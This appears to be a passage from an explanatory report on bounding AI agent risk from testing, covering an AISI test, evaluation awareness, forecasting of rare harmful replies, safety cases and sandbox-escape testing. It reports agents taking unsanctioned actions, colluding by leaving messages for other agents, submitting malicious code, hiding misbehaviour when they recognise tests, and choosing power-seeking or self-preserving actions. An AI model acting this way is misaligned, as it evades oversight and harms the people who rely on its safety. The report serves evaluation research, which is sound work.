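| All models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

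The combined rate of 8.2% describes an arbitrary mix of models, and the intervals are probably too narrow because they assume independent runs. One agent left messages offering to collaborate with others, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single sustained line of activity, so the runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

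Even a precise rate from this test would not be the rate in deployment. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use.

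The rate in ordinary use is an average over many conditions $c$, weighted by how often each one occurs:

$$p_{\text{use}} = \sum_c \Pr(c)\,p_c.$$

AISI's test provides evidence about $p_c$ for one unusual set of conditions. If those conditions applied to one task in 10,000, a rate of 8.2% would add 0.0008 percentage points to the overall risk, but the test did not measure the rate on the other 9,999 tasks. A deployment estimate would need runs with the usual safeguards on and a sample of the tasks that people set in practice. AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is under other conditions. The test is strong evidence that the behaviour is possible, and some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

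The result also depends on what counts as a violation. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and zero cases in 122 runs would give a 95% upper bound of 2.4% if the runs were independent. But that figure depends on the people the agents encountered as well as on the agents. A human reviewer kept the malicious code out of the project, and a less careful reviewer might have accepted it.

#### Agents that recognise a test

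Counting failures in a test bounds the risk in use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. A language model may notice that a situation looks artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness makes covert misbehaviour less common, so a test can make a model look safer than it is.

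Suppose an agent always behaves safely when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, then 2,995 clean episodes (test episodes without a violation) support a bound of about 0.13% on its violation probability in use, instead of the 0.1% they would support if it recognised none. If it recognises 90%, the bound is 1%. If it recognises every test, clean episodes can't give any bound, because a safe agent and one that misbehaves only outside tests produce the same data. This is similar to missing a transition because it is too rare to appear in the data, except that more testing doesn't help.

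The 20.6% figure can't go directly into this calculation, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and recognition may be most common in the tests designed to reveal the most serious failures. Recognition may also make an agent behave worse in tests than in use, if it believes its targets are fictional. AISI's analysis found mixed evidence on whether its agents thought they were in a fictional scenario.

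Testing the agent on tasks from real use makes it harder for the agent to recognize that it is being tested. Monitoring the agent in use avoids the difference between test and use, but it reveals some failures only when they happen.

#### From a thousand tests to a million requests

A model may answer billions of requests a day. If 1,000 test requests produce no harmful reply, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows 3,000 harmful replies per million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from the same number of requests.

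A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless reply many times and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular request produces a harmful reply its elicitation probability. For a specified reply, testers can compute this probability directly from the model's output probabilities, even if that reply never appears. They can therefore measure how close each request came to causing a failure.

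Most of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and use the formula to forecast larger values of $n$.

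Suppose one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts the same proportional drop for each further tenfold increase in $n$. The worst of 10,000 requests should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%.

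The risk over a whole deployment also includes the other requests. If request $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one harmful reply to $n$ requests is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, a million requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of extrapolating from the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

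Across all those sizes, the forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, so most forecasts were useful but some were wrong by a factor of thousands.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, so a reply that gave the same instructions in different words didn't count. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies and looked for a keyword anywhere in the text. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The researchers also tested whether different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. Forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points,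 compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may act differently when it has to decide for itself what to do.

These forecasts have no stated error allowance, so they are not PAC guarantees. They assume that the pattern among the highest test results continues, but a rare kind of request can break that pattern. Suppose one request in 50,000 uses a phrasing that always triggers unsafe behavior. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of missing it, but a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance of including it.

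Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They argue that reaching billions of requests needs only slightly more extrapolation, because the formula becomes a straight line on a suitable logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 requests to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked that the line holds that far. Their experiments also drew test and deployment requests from the same distribution. Attackers who learn from each refusal would change the deployment distribution, as KataGo's opponents did.

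#### What a safety case would require

No single test settles these questions, so some developers propose combining several kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A safety case can include a bound on the violation probability, but it also has to explain why the bound applies in that setting.

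OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers of the most capable models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to foresee.

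The proposal applies while a model is still learning, so the documentation has to cover a policy that keeps changing. Each update may invalidate evidence about the model's own behaviour, but evidence about its containment can last longer, as with a shield, provided the containment also works against a more capable model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company has begun to apply this. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's behaviour, it relies more heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments without live internet access. OpenAI tests the sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to escape.

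As with adaptive stress testing, a search that finds no escape route doesn't bound the chance of an escape. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October, after adding safeguards. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Fixing those vulnerabilities makes the system safer, but the number found doesn't show how many remain.
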